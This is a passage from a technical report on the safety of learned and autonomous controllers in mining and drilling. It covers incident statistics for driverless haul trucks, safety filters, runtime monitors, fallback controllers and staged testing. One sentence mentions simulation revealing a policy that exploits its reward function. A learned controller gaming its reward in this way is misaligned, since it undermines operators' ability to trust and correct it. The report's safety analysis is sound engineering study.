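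The fullest public count comes from Western Australia, where the regulator publishes summaries of incidents that mines report. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched the summaries for January 2010 to May 2021 and found 61 incidents involving automated mining equipment, 53 with haul trucks and 8 with drill rigs. They looked for similar information internationally but found detailed accounts only from Australia.

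Two of the drill-rig incidents involved smoke or fire, and six happened while a rig was moving between drilling positions. In two of the six, the rig hit an earth bank or a trough. Three were collisions or near collisions with another drill, one of which apparently involved the rig that had been given a wrong boundary. In October 2018, a rig heading for a new drill pattern hit a parked light vehicle. Nobody was hurt, and the mine stopped its other autonomous machines while it tested their hazard detection. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, note that the summaries do not explain why obstacle avoidance failed in the drill-rig collisions.

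The haul-truck incidents were more varied:

| Type of incident | Number |
|---|---|
| A manually operated vehicle entered the truck's assigned path | 18, including 7 collisions |
| Loss of traction on a wet road | 10 |
| Mechanical or electrical failure | 10 |
| Truck under manual control at the time | 3 |
| Smoke from a tyre, or a lightning strike | 2 |

These groups appear to account for 43 of the 53. The rest include the accidental switch to manual mode and the reversing truck at Christmas Creek.

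Some of the 61 incidents have little to do with automation. In January 2018, lightning struck an autonomous truck and a tyre exploded, damaging the cab and engine. Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that this might be better described as a serious incident that automation avoided, because no driver was on board. In February 2018, an autonomous truck rolled into a light vehicle after a worker had driven it a short distance manually and parked it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think lost driving skill may have contributed, which would make the incident an indirect effect of automation.

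None of the quoted summaries reports a death, and the worst injuries they describe are the minor ones to the driver of the water cart at Jimblebar. However, the summaries are only a selection, and Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum says it edits the reports before publication.

There seems to be no equivalent public total for the years since May 2021. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues were still using the same 53 haul-truck summaries in March 2024. WorkSafe Western Australia's undated bulletin *Traffic management and vehicle interaction* describes four vehicle incidents without mentioning automation, but these are selected examples, not a count. Individual cases have continued to appear, such as the truck that reversed into an excavator at Goonyella in 2023.

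The missing years matter because the fleet was growing quickly. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were operating worldwide in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and that the total was forecast to exceed 1,800 by the end of 2025.

### Why a count gives no rate

The Western Australian summaries do not give the hours worked, which are needed to calculate an incident rate. If each truck worked 6,000 hours a year and the state had an average of 100 autonomous trucks over the period, 53 incidents would amount to 7.7 per million hours. With an average of 300 trucks, the rate would be 2.6.

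Without operating hours, the incident count cannot show whether trucks or drills are safer. There were almost seven times as many truck incidents as drill incidents, but if there were more than seven times as many trucks as drills, the drills had the higher rate per machine. The count can also rise simply because there are more machines. The worldwide truck fleet grew by 39% in 2022, so truck incidents would have risen by about 39% that year even if each truck had become no more dangerous.

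An absence of incidents is just as hard to interpret. Haight and Burgess-Limerick also examined 91,957 reports of injuries and near misses at US mines from 2010 to 2020. A word search found 76 that seemed to involve automation, but none concerned automated mining equipment. Many involved ordinary devices such as automatic doors, conveyors and, in one case, a welding shield. A search like this would miss an autonomous truck if the report called it only a truck. It also cannot show how many hours autonomous machines worked in the United States, which may have been very few.

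### Jimblebar before and after automation

BHP's Jimblebar mine offers a better comparison because researchers had data on both incidents and truck hours. Pascoe and colleagues used the mine's own database for the financial years 2014 to 2018, when it changed from manual to driverless trucks. They identified 998 truck incidents, compared with 53 autonomous-truck incidents in the regulator's summaries for the whole state over more than 11 years. The Jimblebar figure includes manual trucks and many events too minor for mines to have to report.

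The mine's incident rate fell 91%, from 589 per million truck hours in 2014 to 51 in 2018. The same paper gives averages for the whole period of 968 for manual trucks and 866 for driverless ones, a difference of only 11%. These averages are hard to reconcile with the yearly rates, because the combined average of 921 is higher than the highest rate for any single year, 858. The incidents or the hours must have been counted differently in the two calculations.

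The three averages are consistent with each other and imply about 570 incidents with manual trucks and 430 with driverless ones, in a little over a million hours. If the true rates were equal, a gap of at least 11% would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The study is therefore much weaker evidence of a safety improvement than the 91% figure suggests.

The paper's definition of an incident also affects the comparison. Injuries to the back, shoulder and neck were the largest group, and Pascoe and colleagues link them to heavy loading, long periods of sitting and rough roads. Removing the driver prevents these injuries however well the software drives, so this benefit does not show that the truck is better at avoiding collisions.

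A search of the mine's health and safety incidents missed several truck incidents that the researcher already knew about. The mine had classified a significant portion of the driverless incidents as "financial" instead of "safety", presumably because nobody had been in the cab. A comparison based only on the safety category would have made the driverless trucks look safer than they were.

The kinds of incident also changed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote Pascoe and colleagues' finding that some driverless trucks slid out of their lanes after suddenly detecting an object. The trucks could not distinguish a tumbleweed from a vehicle, so a harmless object could start a dangerous slide.

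Companies began using autonomous trucks commercially in 2008, but Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), was the first such evaluation, according to its abstract.

### Company figures on collisions and near misses

Rio Tinto's comparison is more favourable to automation. Using figures the company supplied, Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that its autonomous sites had about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours, compared with 2.76 at its manual sites. Most of the autonomous sites are in Australia, so differences in roads, training or reporting between countries could explain part of the gap.

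The lower rate must also be based on very few events unless the data cover many years. Even if Rio Tinto had owned every autonomous haul truck in the world in 2022 and run them all day and night, a rate of 0.27 would mean only two or three near misses a year. One or two missed reports could change the rate considerably. A tenfold difference is still too large to dismiss, but it would be more convincing with the numbers of near misses and hours used to calculate it.

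Near-miss counts also depend on what gets reported. An autonomous truck can log every emergency stop, while a driver may not report a close call that nobody else saw, which would make manual sites look safer than they are. But if a company counts automatic stops as normal operation, its autonomous sites will look safer instead. The driverless trucks at Jimblebar had an incident rate more than 3,000 times Rio Tinto's near-miss rate, which shows how much these figures depend on what companies count.

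BHP makes a similar claim about collisions. In a speech in the company's *Western Australia Iron Ore update* (2022), Brandon Craig, who ran its iron ore business in the state, said that autonomous trucks at Jimblebar had led to 75% fewer collision incidents than at BHP's non-autonomous mines, as International Mining reported. He gave no number of collisions or hours, and he compared different mines rather than the same mine before and after automation.

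According to Haight and Burgess-Limerick, BHP reported that potentially fatal events at its Western Australian iron ore mines fell 65% between the 2018 and 2022 financial years. The company attributed this only partly to technology and automation. Craig said the business had gone 11 years without a fatality, so its fatality count could not have shown any improvement from automation.

Caterpillar reports no lost-time injuries in nine years with its autonomous trucks, which numbered more than 550 when it published *Milestone*. The claim comes from the company that sells the system, and it covers only injuries that keep a worker away from a later shift. It does not rule out minor injuries, damaged machines or near misses.

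These comparisons make it likely that replacing drivers has reduced some kinds of harm, particularly injuries to the drivers. They are weaker evidence of how much collisions have fallen. None identifies the trucks' driving software as learned.

### Stuck pipe, broken drill strings and damaged machines

Collisions dominate the mining record, but in a well the most likely damage is to equipment that nobody can see. A drill string can stick because cuttings pack around it, or because the pressure in the well pushes it against porous rock. In the second case, the extra pull needed to free it is roughly

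F = μ × A × Δp

where μ is the friction coefficient, A the area of contact and Δp the amount by which the pressure in the well exceeds the pressure of the fluid in the rock. In the earlier managed pressure drilling (MPD) example, Δp is 16 bar. If the contact area is 2 square metres and μ is 0.2, freeing the pipe takes an extra pull equal to the weight of about 65 tonnes. If the choke sensor reads 20 bar too low and the controller raises the pressure to compensate, this increases to almost 150 tonnes. The pull could exceed what the hoist or the pipe can bear.

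A string can also break after stick-slip has twisted it many thousands of times. The crew then tries to retrieve the lower part and, if that fails, drills a new hole around it. The cost is approximately

cost = daily cost of the rig × days lost + value of the lost equipment

The same command can do ten times as much financial damage on one rig as on another. For illustration, seven lost days would cost $350,000 on a land rig at $50,000 a day and $3.5 million on an offshore rig at $500,000 a day, before counting the lost tools.

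There seems to be no public case in which investigators traced a stuck pipe or broken drill string to a learned controller. This is weak evidence that learned controllers have not caused such failures, because pipe also gets stuck on manually controlled rigs, and a crew might blame the rock or poor hole cleaning without examining the software's commands.

The damage in the mining record is easier to attribute, but the summaries that Haight and Burgess-Limerick quote do not give repair costs or downtime. A scraped bucket and a written-off truck may each count as one incident.

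### Fluid loss, spills and gas

Most of the drilling fluid that escapes into fractured rock stays underground, and the main effects may be the cost of replacing it and damage to the reservoir. But losing fluid can also lead to a kick, in which formation fluid flows into the well. In the 3,000-metre well used in the earlier examples, a 100-metre drop in the fluid level would lower the pressure at the bottom by about 15 bar, almost the whole margin. An error that makes the pressure too high can therefore end in a kick.

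A surface spill requires a further failure, because tanks, drains and valves normally contain the fluid. The 12 cubic metres of formation fluid that entered the well on Mærsk Gallant are the size of the kick, not the volume of a spill.

Gas is more dangerous than liquid because it expands as it rises. At constant temperature, one cubic metre of an ideal gas at 476 bar would fill about 470 cubic metres at the surface. The expanding gas pushes drilling fluid out of the well, which lowers the pressure and lets in more gas. A small kick can therefore become a blowout if the crew or the software reacts late.

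The gas release on Deepsea Bollsta shows how serious such an event can be, but it happened after a person misread a log, so it does not count as harm from automation.

### Injuries and deaths

The incidents in the mining record could have caused much more harm than they did. Pascoe and colleagues describe 400-tonne haul trucks. If one of them hits a stationary 2.5-tonne vehicle at 40 kilometres per hour and the two move on together, the truck slows by only about 0.25 kilometres per hour. The smaller vehicle goes from rest to almost 40 kilometres per hour in an instant, and the truck may also run over it.

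Pascoe and colleagues cite five fatal incidents involving manually driven haul trucks in Western Australia between 2000 and 2012. Several incidents with autonomous trucks could also have been fatal. In June 2019, a water cart stopped three metres from an autonomous truck at an intersection after the cart's driver misread the truck's position on a screen. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think a fatal accident could plausibly happen if a driver trusted an autonomous truck to stop and the road was wet.

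People on foot are even more exposed. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes two trucks that moved off while operators were trying to board them. Nobody was injured, but according to the report, the injuries could have been serious. An operator could, for example, have been crushed by a truck or trapped against it.

Keeping people away from the machines appears to work well. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues found no reports of injuries with autonomous underground loaders, which more than 50 mines have installed since 2006. Mines usually isolate the areas where these loaders run, but loaders have been activated in an isolated area while people were working at another face. The loaders' record is a poor guide to the risk from excavators on open building sites.

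Blowouts are rarer than collisions but can kill many people at once. The 2010 blowout on Deepwater Horizon killed 11, and the 2018 blowout at the Pryor Trust well, where drillers had switched off an alarm system, killed five. No learned controller is known to have contributed to either, but a similar accident could happen if a controller let a kick develop and the other barriers also failed.

### Faults that never reach the record

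There is even less public information on automated drilling than on mining. Ottermo and colleagues used documents, the group interviews described earlier and an industry workshop to study how Norwegian drilling companies report faults in automated systems. They found no standard way of reporting that would let companies share information. The companies also lacked well-established internal rules on which incidents and near misses to report and how to report them.

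Norwegian regulations already require companies to collect data that matter for safety, but it is hard to decide which events qualify. If a driller overrides the software for a minute and the well stays under control, one company may record a deviation and another may record nothing. Reports can also go into a safety and quality system or a maintenance system, so a search of one may miss faults recorded in the other. The search at Jimblebar similarly missed incidents filed as financial.

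Uneven reporting distorts the mix of incidents as well as the total. Suppose 200 sensor faults and 10 collisions occur, and crews report 5% of the faults and half of the collisions. The record will contain 10 faults and 5 collisions. Sensor faults will appear twice as common as collisions, when they are 20 times as common.

Interviewees worried that extra reporting would distract drillers from an already complex process, and that attention to minor faults could lead to poor handling of serious ones. Ottermo and colleagues therefore favour automatic reporting with some filtering. Some of the data may already exist, because a drilling recorder logs measurements, commands, screens and alarms, but a person would still have to explain why the driller intervened.

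The study was preliminary, done when only a few rigs had automated drilling systems, and its interviews could not measure how many faults go unreported. But it found that companies lack common rules, and that alone makes a low incident count unreliable evidence of safety.

### What the record allows one to conclude about learned controllers

The mining summaries do not describe how engineers built the software, and even a paper about artificial intelligence may not make this clear. Pascoe and colleagues list machine learning among their keywords, but the control system they describe coordinates trucks by giving each one exclusive use of a section of road. This is a conventional method of traffic control, although the trucks could also contain learned components for other tasks.

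A failure rate for learned controllers cannot be calculated from these records because the number of incidents involving them and their operating hours are both unknown. The records also cannot show whether learned controllers fail more or less often than rule-based ones.

When the control software changes, past accidents are a better guide to severity than to frequency. A truck weighs the same whoever or whatever is driving it, and gas expands the same way whether a neural network or a hand-written rule opened the choke. The harm that conventional machines have caused is therefore a reasonable guide to the harm a learned controller could cause in the same place, if it controls the same equipment.

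Companies that run learned controllers could measure how often they fail, but it would take a long time for serious accidents. If accidents happen independently at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in N hours is

e^(−λN)

If serious accidents occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in N hours is e^(−λN), which falls to 5% when λN is about 3. An accident-free record of N hours is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 3/N per hour. If ten excavators each worked 2,000 hours in a year without a serious accident, the true rate could still be as high as 150 per million hours. Showing that it was below one per million would take 3 million accident-free hours, or 150 years for the same ten machines.

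A larger fleet would gather evidence about serious accidents faster, but Bedrock's excavators began working without operators only in August 2026. After retraining, hours worked under the old policy are also weaker evidence about the new one. Near misses and manual takeovers happen more often than serious accidents, so they could reveal a difference between two policies much earlier, as long as the company counts them the same way for both.

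## Limits, fault detection and fallback during operation

Proving that a learned controller rarely causes serious accidents could take millions of operating hours, so engineers also add safeguards to limit the harm from its errors. Fixed limits cap the controller's commands, and a safety filter changes any command that would take the machine outside its allowed operating range. A detector checks for conditions unlike those in training, and a fallback takes over when the controller is no longer trustworthy. An independent safety system can shut the machine down regardless of what the other software does.

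### Fixed command limits

In *Precision at Speed*, Canales, Nan and colleagues (2026) used fixed limits while a learned controller practised directly on an 11.5-ton Menzi Muck excavator, with no simulator or human examples beforehand. Each valve command was capped at 50% of its full value in the first round of practice, and the cap rose by 10 percentage points a round until it reached 100%. Another rule removed any part of a command that would push a joint out of its permitted range. After 40 minutes of practice, the arm followed set paths at high speed with an average error of less than a centimetre. The task was to trace paths, so the result does not cover digging.

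An engineer can check a fixed limit by reading it, and the limit works however bad the policy is. But it ignores the surroundings. Half speed may be harmless on an empty site but dangerous beside a truck. Limiting commands also does not stop a machine that is already moving. If a joint turns at 0.3 radians per second and the hydraulics respond 0.3 seconds late, the joint passes its limit by about 5 degrees.

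Limits also cover only the hazards that someone wrote down. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that operators and product managers often assume safety constraints without specifying them.

### Safety filters

A safety filter takes the current state into account. It uses a model of the machine to predict the result of each command, then solves a small optimisation problem:

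choose the command u that minimises (u − policy's command)²

subject to the predicted next state staying within the limits

If the policy's command meets the condition, it goes through unchanged. The limits must exclude states that are safe now but leave no way to stay safe. For example, a truck one metre from the road's edge and heading towards it at 40 kilometres per hour is still on the road, but no command can keep it there.

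Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, add a setting for how early the filter intervenes. If h is the remaining safety margin, the filter requires

next h ≥ (1 − s) × current h

where s is between 0 and 1. At s = 1, a command may use up the whole margin in one step. A smaller s makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently.

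In the earlier MPD example, the bottomhole pressure is 476 bar and the well takes a kick below 460, so h is 16 bar. Suppose a policy repeatedly commands a 20-bar drop and, in the filter's model, each command changes the pressure by exactly the commanded amount. With s = 1, the filter allows a drop of 16 bar, which reaches the limit in one step. With s = 0.25, it allows 4 bar, then 3, then 2.25, and the pressure approaches 460 without crossing it.

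Wabersich and colleagues at Bosch tested their filter on an electric motor whose controller must act every 150 microseconds. They solved the optimisation in advance for 127 regions of operation, so the computer only had to find the right region and apply a simple formula. The slowest case took 28.04 microseconds. The test used commands from a step change in the requested voltage rather than from a learned policy, but the calculation is the same for both.

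The guarantee is harder to transfer because it assumes a linear model and disturbances of limited size. Hydraulic valves with dead zones do not fit a linear model well. Larger systems also need more computing time. For a simulated chain of five pendulums, each decision took 3.4 milliseconds on average, which would still be fast enough for most heavy machines. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) derive a direct formula for the filtered command, which reduces computation by removing the need to run a general-purpose solver at every step.

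*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested filters on learned robot-arm policies. A filter that used an exact copy of the simulator raised the share of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of policy and benchmark. Even with this exact model, the filter turned as many as seven safe runs unsafe in each combination. Real machines have no exact simulator, so these gains are best treated as optimistic.

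### Wrong models and faulty sensors

Suppose the choke in the pressure example has twice the effect that the filter's model assumes. With s = 1, the filter allows a 16-bar drop, but the pressure falls by 32 bar to 444 and the well takes a kick. With s = 0.25, the filter allows a 4-bar drop and the pressure falls by 8, then it allows 2 and the pressure falls by 4, and the pressure stays above 460. If the true effect is g times the assumed one, each step multiplies the margin by 1 − gs. The margin stays positive while gs is below one, so s = 0.25 keeps it positive as long as the true effect is less than four times the assumed one.

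A small s gives less protection against a steady loss that the model omits. If such a loss also lowers the pressure by 1 bar per step while the policy keeps commanding lower pressure, the filter with s = 0.25 lets the pressure fall below 460 bar on the sixth step. The pressure eventually settles 4 bar below the limit, compared with 1 bar for s = 1. The filter can prevent this by reserving an extra bar of margin at every step, but its designers have to know roughly how large the loss could be.

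The filter gives even less protection against a faulty sensor. With the earlier 20-bar bias on the choke gauge, the calculated bottomhole pressure is 496 bar when the true value is 476. A policy with a 476-bar target therefore commands a 20-bar drop. With s = 0.25, the filter allows 9 bar in the first step, 6.75 in the second and the remaining 4.25 in the third. The calculated pressure is then on target, but the true pressure is 456 bar and the well takes a kick, two steps later than it would have without the filter.

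Designers can add a margin for measurement error, but in this well a 20-bar margin would require a calculated pressure of at least 480 bar, above the target. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) notes that a common type of margin stays fixed while the error varies, so it may still allow violations. Here, a second gauge that fails independently of the first would help more than any tuning of the filter.

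### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Some filters are themselves learned and can fail for the same reason as the policy. According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), such a filter can become unreliable when it starts from an unfamiliar state. The paper's method halts the robot if the filter cannot keep its uncertainty below a threshold, which requires a way to measure unfamiliarity.

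One measure is distance from the training data. Checking each reading separately is not enough, because a combination can be strange when its parts are normal. Suppose weight on bit and torque had a correlation of 0.9 in training. If z₁ and z₂ are their distances from the average in standard deviations, the combined distance d is given by

d² = (z₁² − 2 × 0.9 × z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − 0.9²)

When weight and torque are both two standard deviations above their means, d is about 2. When weight is two standard deviations above its mean and torque is two below, d is about 9, even though neither reading is unusual on its own. A broken drill string or a failed sensor could produce this pattern. The check works before the policy acts, but it misses a new rock layer that leaves the readings unchanged.

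Engineers can also estimate uncertainty by training several networks on the same data from different starting points and measuring how much their predictions disagree. The networks tend to agree where they had many examples and disagree where they had few. Canales and colleagues trained such a group and describe the disagreement as a proxy for uncertainty, but their planner used only the average prediction, so the excavator did not slow down when the networks disagreed. Networks trained on the same faulty data can also agree on a wrong answer.

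Prediction error is the difference between what a model predicted and what happened. *When World Models Lie* (2026) uses this error to make a safety filter more cautious while the robot is running. The error can reveal a hidden change, such as harder rock that slows the bit at the usual weight. But it can only be measured after a command has taken effect, and in a well the readings may arrive late.

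### Missed faults and false alarms

How unfamiliar a condition is to a learned controller can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, a learned policy swung the 5-tonne skid-steer loader up to balance on two wheels. The policy was trained on arm angles from 29 to 31 degrees and did not receive the angle as an input. On the real loader, it succeeded in all 12 trials at 31 degrees and all 11 at 28 degrees. At 34 degrees, it failed in 3 of 14 trials, and the bucket hit the ground.

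A detector that blocked every angle outside the training range would have prevented all three failures, but it would also have blocked 22 successful trials. Raising the upper threshold to 33 degrees and ignoring low angles would have cut the false alarms to 11, but the engineers could only have known to do this after the tests.

False alarms accumulate when a detector runs continuously. If it checks once a second and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a 12-hour shift averages about 43 false alarms. Requiring several alarms in a row helps less than expected, because successive readings are similar and tend to be wrong together.

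Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, limit the false-alarm rate over a whole run instead. Their monitor follows a danger score B that is at least 1 outside the safe region and, if the system behaves as it did in training, should not rise on average. After each step, it multiplies its evidence by

1 + λ × (change in B)

where λ sets the sensitivity. It raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α, and the chance of a false alarm at any time in the run is then at most α.

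Suppose, for example, that λ is 5 and B rises from 0.1 by 0.05 per step. Each step multiplies the evidence by 1.25. With α = 5%, the alarm comes after 14 steps, when B is 0.8. With α = 1%, it comes after 21 steps, but the machine has already left the safe region at step 18. Reducing false alarms therefore delays the alarm, in this example until it is too late to keep the machine in the safe region. Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on a learned robot policy, where coupling it to a preset intervention reduced unsafe runs. The calculation added only 0.43 milliseconds per step.

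*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found a similar trade-off in simulated monitoring of general machine-learning systems. One common detector gave frequent false alarms when it compared batches of fewer than about 200 samples. Collecting 200 samples at one reading per second takes more than three minutes. The stick-slip oscillation in the earlier example would have stopped the bit by then.

Designers can also set the threshold using the most critical situations. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for an electricity network that hands over to a conventional optimiser when its uncertainty is high. The researchers set the threshold so that the fallback covers a chosen share of the critical situations in a calibration set. If they choose 95%, they accept that the fallback will miss 5% of those situations, and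 that choice also determines the number of unnecessary handovers. The 95% may not hold for kinds of emergency missing from the calibration set.

### Switching to a fallback controller

In *Synthesis of Deep Neural Networks with Safe Robust Adaptive Control*, Heydari Shahna and Mattila (2025) tested most of these layers together on a 6,000-kilogram wheeled vehicle. The vehicle starts under the control of two neural networks, one for each side, trained on a million recorded pairs of wheel speed and motor speed. If the difference between desired and measured wheel speed exceeds a limit that settles at 0.02 metres per second, a conventional adaptive controller takes over. If the difference then exceeds a wider limit, which settles at about 0.04 metres per second, the system shuts down.

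During one run, the researchers raised the motor commands by 15%. The speed error crossed the first limit, the conventional controller took over, and the vehicle was following its target speed again about two seconds later, though less accurately than before. The switch is latched, so the network stays off for the rest of the session. This prevents a cycle in which the error shrinks, the network takes control again, and the same disturbance pushes the error back over the limit.

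The test was easier than it sounds. The conventional controller receives the measured speed, but the network receives only the desired speed and so could not correct the disturbance. The result therefore supports using feedback more than it supports choosing conventional control over learned control. The vehicle's left side was also moving at only about 0.15 metres per second, and none of the three experiments triggered the shutdown.

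A conventional fallback can be less robust than the learned controller it replaces. In simulations by Agyei and colleagues, the conventional controller became unstable when the actuators reached their limits and the system behaved differently from the model, while all four learned controllers remained stable. The researchers used the same tuning weights for the conventional controller on every system, so one tuned for this case might have stayed stable. A fallback should still be tested in the conditions likely to trigger it, and pass, because those conditions are usually worse than normal operation.

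### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a machine can be unsafe, although many designs treat a stop as the final safe state. When the skid-steer loader was balancing on two wheels, sending it no commands caused a severe impact and left it rocking back and forth. A learned landing routine instead drove forward at full speed to bring the raised wheels down, then drove backward to soften the contact. The conventional controller in the comparison could not do this landing, so the fallback was also learned.

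*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) gives a more general rule. The policy may issue a command only if a backup controller could still bring the machine to a stable state afterward and keep it there. Designers therefore have to identify a stable state for each machine and a way to reach it before they can decide when the policy must give up control.

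When the pumps stop in the example well, the weight of the drilling fluid falls 19 bar short of the pressure needed to keep formation fluid out. The choke must then hold at least 19 bar, and 35 bar to stay at the target pressure. A fallback that stopped the pumps and opened the choke would cause a kick. Closing the choke while the pumps kept running would be just as bad, because the pressure would rise by almost 6 bar a second if the well holds 114 cubic metres of fluid that shrinks by 0.005% per bar and the pumps add 2 cubic metres a minute.

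The fallback for this well therefore has to slow the pumps and close the choke together, then check that the trapped pressure holds. If the pressure leaks away at 1 bar a minute, the crew has 16 minutes before it falls from 35 bar to 19. They can close the blowout preventer. A more lasting solution is to restart the pumps with choke control and replace the fluid with one whose density is at least 1,563 kilograms per cubic metre, which takes about an hour at that pumping rate.

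A motionless drill string can stick, so where possible the fallback should lift the bit off the bottom, keep the fluid circulating and turn the pipe slowly. The lift must also be slow because pulling the pipe lowers the pressure below it. At 10,000 newton-metres of torque and the stiffness used in the stick-slip example, the string is twisted by about three turns. Cutting the motor's power would let it spin back, which could loosen the threaded joints, so the motor should release the twist gradually. However, if the stop is for a person near the rotating pipe, rotation has to end at once, so the fallback needs the reason for the stop as an input.

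For a haul truck on a wet ramp, much of the work has to happen before the emergency. Rearranging the earlier stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed from which the truck can stop within a clear distance D:

v = √[2gD(μ cos θ − sin θ)]

On a 7-degree slope with 40 metres clear, a truck can stop from about 69 kilometres per hour when μ is 0.6, but only from about 28 when μ is 0.2. Above 28 on the wet ramp, it cannot stop safely, however good its fallback is. The fallback should also brake gently enough to keep the truck in its lane, and the speed limit should be lower still on bends.

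*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) starts from a filter that monitors this kind of stopping margin and blends in braking when it gets too small, then makes the filter more conservative when the policy's confidence is low. On a ramp, this would work better than a sudden full stop, provided that low grip also lowers the policy's confidence. If the policy has no information about the road surface, its confidence might stay high on a wet road.

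An excavator can usually stop, but not instantly. If its upper body swings at 0.8 radians per second and decelerates at 1 radian per second squared, a bucket at a reach of 8 metres travels another 2.6 metres before stopping. A response delay of 0.55 seconds adds 3.5 metres. The software therefore has to trigger the stop while the bucket is still more than 6 metres from a person, measured along its path. It should then hold the bucket in place until someone confirms that the ground below is clear, since lowering it automatically could crush a person.

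### Independence between layers

Multiple safety layers give much less protection if the same fault can disable them all. Suppose a safety filter and a shutdown system each fail 1% of the times they are needed. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. If a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, both fail about once in 925 times. Adding a third layer that the same cause also disables only improves this to about once in 1,000.

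All the layers on Heydari Shahna and Mattila's vehicle rely on the same wheel-speed measurements. Neither the switch to the fallback nor the shutdown would activate if a sensor kept showing the desired speed, or if the wheels turned at the right speed while the vehicle slid sideways. An independent system would need another measurement, such as speed over the ground from radar.

It also needs its own computer, power supply and means of stopping the machine, and the main software must not be able to change its limits. In a well, a shutdown system that closes the same choke as the policy cannot help when that choke jams. It could instead close a valve in the blowout preventer, but a separate device also needs regular testing, as the leaking valve on Mærsk Gallant showed. Two separate computers will both get the pressure wrong if they calculate it from the same mistyped fluid density. The crew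 may not be an independent check either if they rely on the same gauge.

The loader had some protections that didn't use software. A bar with a roller at the back kept it from tipping over backward, and extra wheels protected the bucket if it fell forward. A physical switch controlled whether the computer could drive. A pressure relief valve similarly protects against too much pressure in a well, but not against too little.

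Simple shutdown systems are easier to keep independent, but they often have only one action. Brakes that engage when power fails need no computer, yet they may lock the wheels on a wet ramp. A shutdown system with a map, a friction estimate and a choice of responses would address this, but it would share more inputs with the main controller. It is better to keep the shutdown system simple and use the other layers to keep the truck slow enough that hard braking is acceptable.

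The policy should also rarely need the outer layers. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* allows for a backup controller but advises against relying on it. A shutdown that fails 1% of the time will fail about ten times a year if the policy needs it 1,000 times a year, but about once in ten years if constrained training reduces the need to ten times a year.

### The cost of conservative limits

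Slowing a truck from 40 to 28 kilometres per hour on a one-kilometre ramp adds 39 seconds, or about 2% of a 30-minute haul cycle. If the ramp is wet on one day in ten and the lower limit applies only then, the average loss is 0.2%. A limit that responds to conditions therefore loses much less time than a permanent one, but a person or system has to detect that the road is wet. False stops can lose more time than either limit, since three in a 12-hour shift, each taking ten minutes to clear, use up 4% of the shift.

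*Robust Deep Learning Control with Guaranteed Performance for Safe and Reliable Robotization* (Heydari Shahna, 2025) argues that a failure can damage industrial trust and investment as well as equipment. This gives companies a reason to accept losing some production to safety stops. Crews may be less willing to accept the stops, because they experience every unnecessary one but rarely learn when a stop has prevented an accident.

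*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* describes engineers ignoring or disabling monitors that alert too often, much as the drillers at Pryor Trust switched off their alarm system. A more sensitive safeguard can therefore be less effective. If a filter catches 99% of dangerous commands when it is on, but its interruptions lead the crew to switch it off 20% of the time, it catches 79% overall. A filter that catches 90% when it is on, and stays on 98% of the time, catches 88% overall.

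These figures assume that dangerous commands are equally likely whether the filter is on or off. But crews may be most tempted to switch it off when the hole is difficult or the job is late, which would make the sensitive filter's result worse. Wabersich and colleagues' setting s partly helps, because earlier and gentler corrections disrupt the work less than sudden ones. However, a crew that can adjust s can also raise it to 1 to drill faster, which removes the protection against an inaccurate model.

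## Testing and legal requirements before deployment

Before deployment, a company has to decide whether a learned controller is ready to give commands. Developers usually gather evidence for this decision in stages, starting with simulation and recorded data, then moving to tests with the real control hardware, advisory mode, and finally supervised closed-loop operation. The later stages put people and equipment at more risk, but they reveal failures that the earlier ones cannot.

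### From simulation to supervised operation

Simulation is the cheapest way to find out whether a policy exploits its reward function or responds badly to rare events. Engineers can simulate thousands of kicks without endangering a well. They still need evidence from real machines because simulators don't fully reproduce real conditions.

In replay, engineers feed recorded readings from a real machine into the policy and compare its commands with those the crew gave. This can reveal mismatched units, poor handling of noise or missing readings, and commands that an experienced driller would consider strange. Replay cannot show the results of commands that nobody gave. Suppose a driller drilled smoothly with 100 kilonewtons of weight on bit, while the policy would have chosen 130. The record contains no readings at 130 in that rock, so engineers cannot tell from it whether the bit would have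 drilled faster or gone into stick-slip. If the policy agrees with the driller on 950 of 1,000 recorded decisions, the other 50, where the policy would change what the machine does, remain untested.

Replay also breaks the feedback loop, because each recorded reading follows from the driller's last command, not the policy's. The choke controller in the earlier delay example corrected its full error using readings one step old, which made the pressure swing by 10 bar indefinitely. If engineers replayed a record in which a driller had kept the pressure steady, that controller would issue small, sensible-looking commands and the swings would not appear. Replay works better where commands barely affect later readings, as with Patterson-UTI's generators.

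Next, engineers can run hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect the machine's actual control computer to a simulated machine. These tests reveal timing faults, such as a policy that takes 40 milliseconds per decision on a workstation but might take 180 on the rig's computer, too slow for a controller that must act every 100 milliseconds. Engineers can also unplug a sensor, freeze a signal, or restore a lost connection while an old command is still queued. The rock and soil are still simulated, so this stage does little to test the policy against unfamiliar ground.

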